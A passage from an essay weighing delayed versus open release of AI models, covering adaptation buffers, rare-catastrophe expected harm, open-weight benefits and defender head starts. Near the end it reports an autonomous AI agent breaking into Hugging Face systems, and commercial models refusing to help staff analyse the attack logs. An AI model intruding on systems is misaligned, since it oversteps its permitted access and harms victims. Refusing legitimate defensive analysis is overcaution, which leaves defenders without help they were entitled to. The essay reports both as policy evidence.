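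In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner argues that falling costs would make controls on a fixed AI capability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, more invasive and less effective over time. Each year more people can afford to build a model with that capability, so regulators would have to watch more people. Policies aimed at the most advanced models avoid this problem because only a few developers can afford to build those models. Toner compares controlling a fixed capability to controlling nuclear weapons in a world where they needed less and less uranium, until inspectors had to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land.

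Toner calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer", and argues that society should use it to train the operators of critical infrastructure, build defensive tools, screen orders for synthetic DNA and stockpile protective equipment. Toner supports limited delays that lengthen the buffer, but opposes trying to permanently stop a capability from spreading.

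Better forecasting can also give defenders more time to prepare before attackers gain access. If defenders foresee a capability and start preparing three months before the model exists, the harm estimated by the delay model falls by 22%, exactly as much as if attackers gained access three months later. Honest users lose nothing, and the benefit remains even if a substitute becomes available early. However, people have to act on the forecast before they can check it against an actual model.

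Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, is more pessimistic about restriction. The debate would be moot if attackers already had an equivalent model, but AISI measured a gap of four to seven months. In the illustrative case with no lag and τ of 12 months, that gap would still avert between 340 and 530 units. This estimate again depends on defences improving throughout the gap. Toner admits that adaptation could fail if AI advances very quickly, if several threats arrive together, or if someone finds a way to make existing public models much more dangerous.

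### Rare catastrophes

An average rate of harm describes fraud better than it describes an attack that may never happen but could kill thousands. Suppose that, at time 0, releasing the model would create a one in 1,000 chance per month of an attack causing a million units of harm, and that this chance falls as defences improve. The expected harm starts at 1,000 units a month, ten times the rate in the earlier examples. With no lag and τ of 12 months, a six-month delay averts about 4,700 units on average, although there is a more than 99% chance that no attack would have happened in those six months even without the delay. A six-month trial with no attack would lower the developer's estimate of the probability that the danger was real only from 50% to 49.9%.

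This is a strong argument for caution, but it depends on a probability that nobody can measure from past incidents. If the initial chance is one in 100,000 a month, the same delay averts only 47 units. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) tries to make such assumptions explicit by converting companies' limits on hacking ability into expected annual harm under different forms of release, though its figures are also illustrative.

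When the danger is uncertain, releasing a model gradually can be better than releasing it to everyone at once or withholding it. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) distinguishes learning by using a technology, which may spread something dangerous irreversibly, from learning by waiting, which postpones its benefits. It finds that a cap on how fast the technology can grow, adjusted as people learn, gives the best guarantee against the worst case. A developer can apply such a cap to a hosted model by admitting users gradually, but cannot apply one to published weights.

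### What honest users lose

A delay also costs honest users something every month. If they would gain *b* units of benefit a month, measured on the same scale as the harm, another month of waiting is worthwhile only while it averts more than *b*. The delay that gives the best overall result is then

τ × ln(*v*₀/*b*) − *L*,

where ln is the natural logarithm. If the formula gives a negative number, the developer should release the model immediately. With *v*₀ = 100, τ = 12 and *b* = 50, the best delay is 8.3 months if offenders start at once, 2.3 months if they take six months, and zero if they take two years. Each extra month of adoption lag shortens the best delay by a month. Whatever the formula gives, the developer should stop waiting when a substitute reaches the offenders, since further delay would cost honest users something and avert nothing.

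Benefits and harms are very hard to put on the same scale. Kapoor and colleagues describe some benefits of open weights. A hospital or bank can run an open model on its own computers without sending confidential data to another company. Scientists can repeat an experiment years later, which may be impossible with a hosted model once its developer retires it. Gated access may preserve some of a model's other benefits, but not these.

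Commey compares four policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions about harms, benefits and substitutes. Open weights with safeguards was the best policy in 43.6% of the combinations, a head start for selected defenders followed by public release in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3%, and open weights with minimal restrictions in 6.8%. These figures depend on the assumptions tested, so they are not the probabilities that each policy is right. With a wider range of assumptions, controlled access was best in 32.3% of cases, and with a narrower range, in 7.7%. The size of the benefits affected the ranking at least as much as how quickly attackers found substitutes.

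### Who keeps the model

A withheld model is still available to its developer and anyone the developer chooses. Kapoor and colleagues object that developers of closed models decide alone what behaviour is acceptable, even when much of society depends on those models. If many products rely on the same few models, one fault can also affect all of those products.

Because developers have commercial motives, their decisions to delay or release a model are not good evidence of what would be best for society. Commey points out that controlled access protects a developer's revenue and gives it data about its users, whether or not the restriction makes anyone safer. A developer may therefore withhold a model for too long. It may also publish weights too early to win users or undercut a competitor, even though misuse harms other people.

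Government control has its own drawbacks. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* cites the inspections, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation that went into limiting nuclear weapons. Those limits were at least partly enforceable because nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, whereas an AI model is a file that people can copy.

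A short delay with a fixed end raises this problem much less than a permanent one. But publishing the model would not remove all of the developer's power, because the richest companies would still tend to build the next model first.

### Defenders who need the model

Withholding a model from everyone can leave defenders without the tool they need to prepare. In Landolt and colleagues' game, defenders benefit only when they have a better model than attackers. Early access gives them one, whereas a public release gives both sides the new model and a complete embargo leaves both with the old one. The paper's estimates of what each side can do came from a panel of language models, so its conclusion about who should get access first is more reliable than any estimate of how long the head start should be.

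A head start works only if defenders finish installing their protection before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. Commey gives the probability as

μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − exp(−(μ + λ) × *w*)),

where *w* is the length of the head start in years, and μ and λ are the yearly rates at which defenders finish and attackers find a substitute. If defenders need two years on average and attackers three months, a one-year head start has an 11% chance of success, and making it longer hardly helps. If defenders need about five months and attackers about 13, even a six-month head start has about a 60% chance. Speeding up repairs can therefore be more useful than extending the delay.

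Defenders outside the chosen group may wait longest for a substitute. In Commey's illustrative baseline, they take an average of 17 months to get one, compared with 13 months for sophisticated attackers. Restriction then delays these defenders more than the attackers it was meant to stop, but it may still be worthwhile if it keeps the model from enough opportunists.

An incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, shows how restrictions on models can hinder defenders. In July 2026 the company disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into parts of its systems. When its staff tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, the models refused because the records contained real attack commands. The staff completed the analysis of more than 17,000 recorded events with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model they ran on their own machines. OpenAI later identified the main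 driver of the intrusion as one of its internal research models, which was unavailable to the public and was running with reduced safeguards during tests.

But many defenders need more basic things than the newest model. Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026) describes a security company, Aisle, that finds flaws with a mix of commercial and specially trained open models, at a fraction of the cost of the most advanced ones. Axios also reports that many medium-sized companies lack the money or security staff to keep up with AI-assisted attacks. These companies would gain little from early access to a powerful model unless someone also helped them install the fixes.
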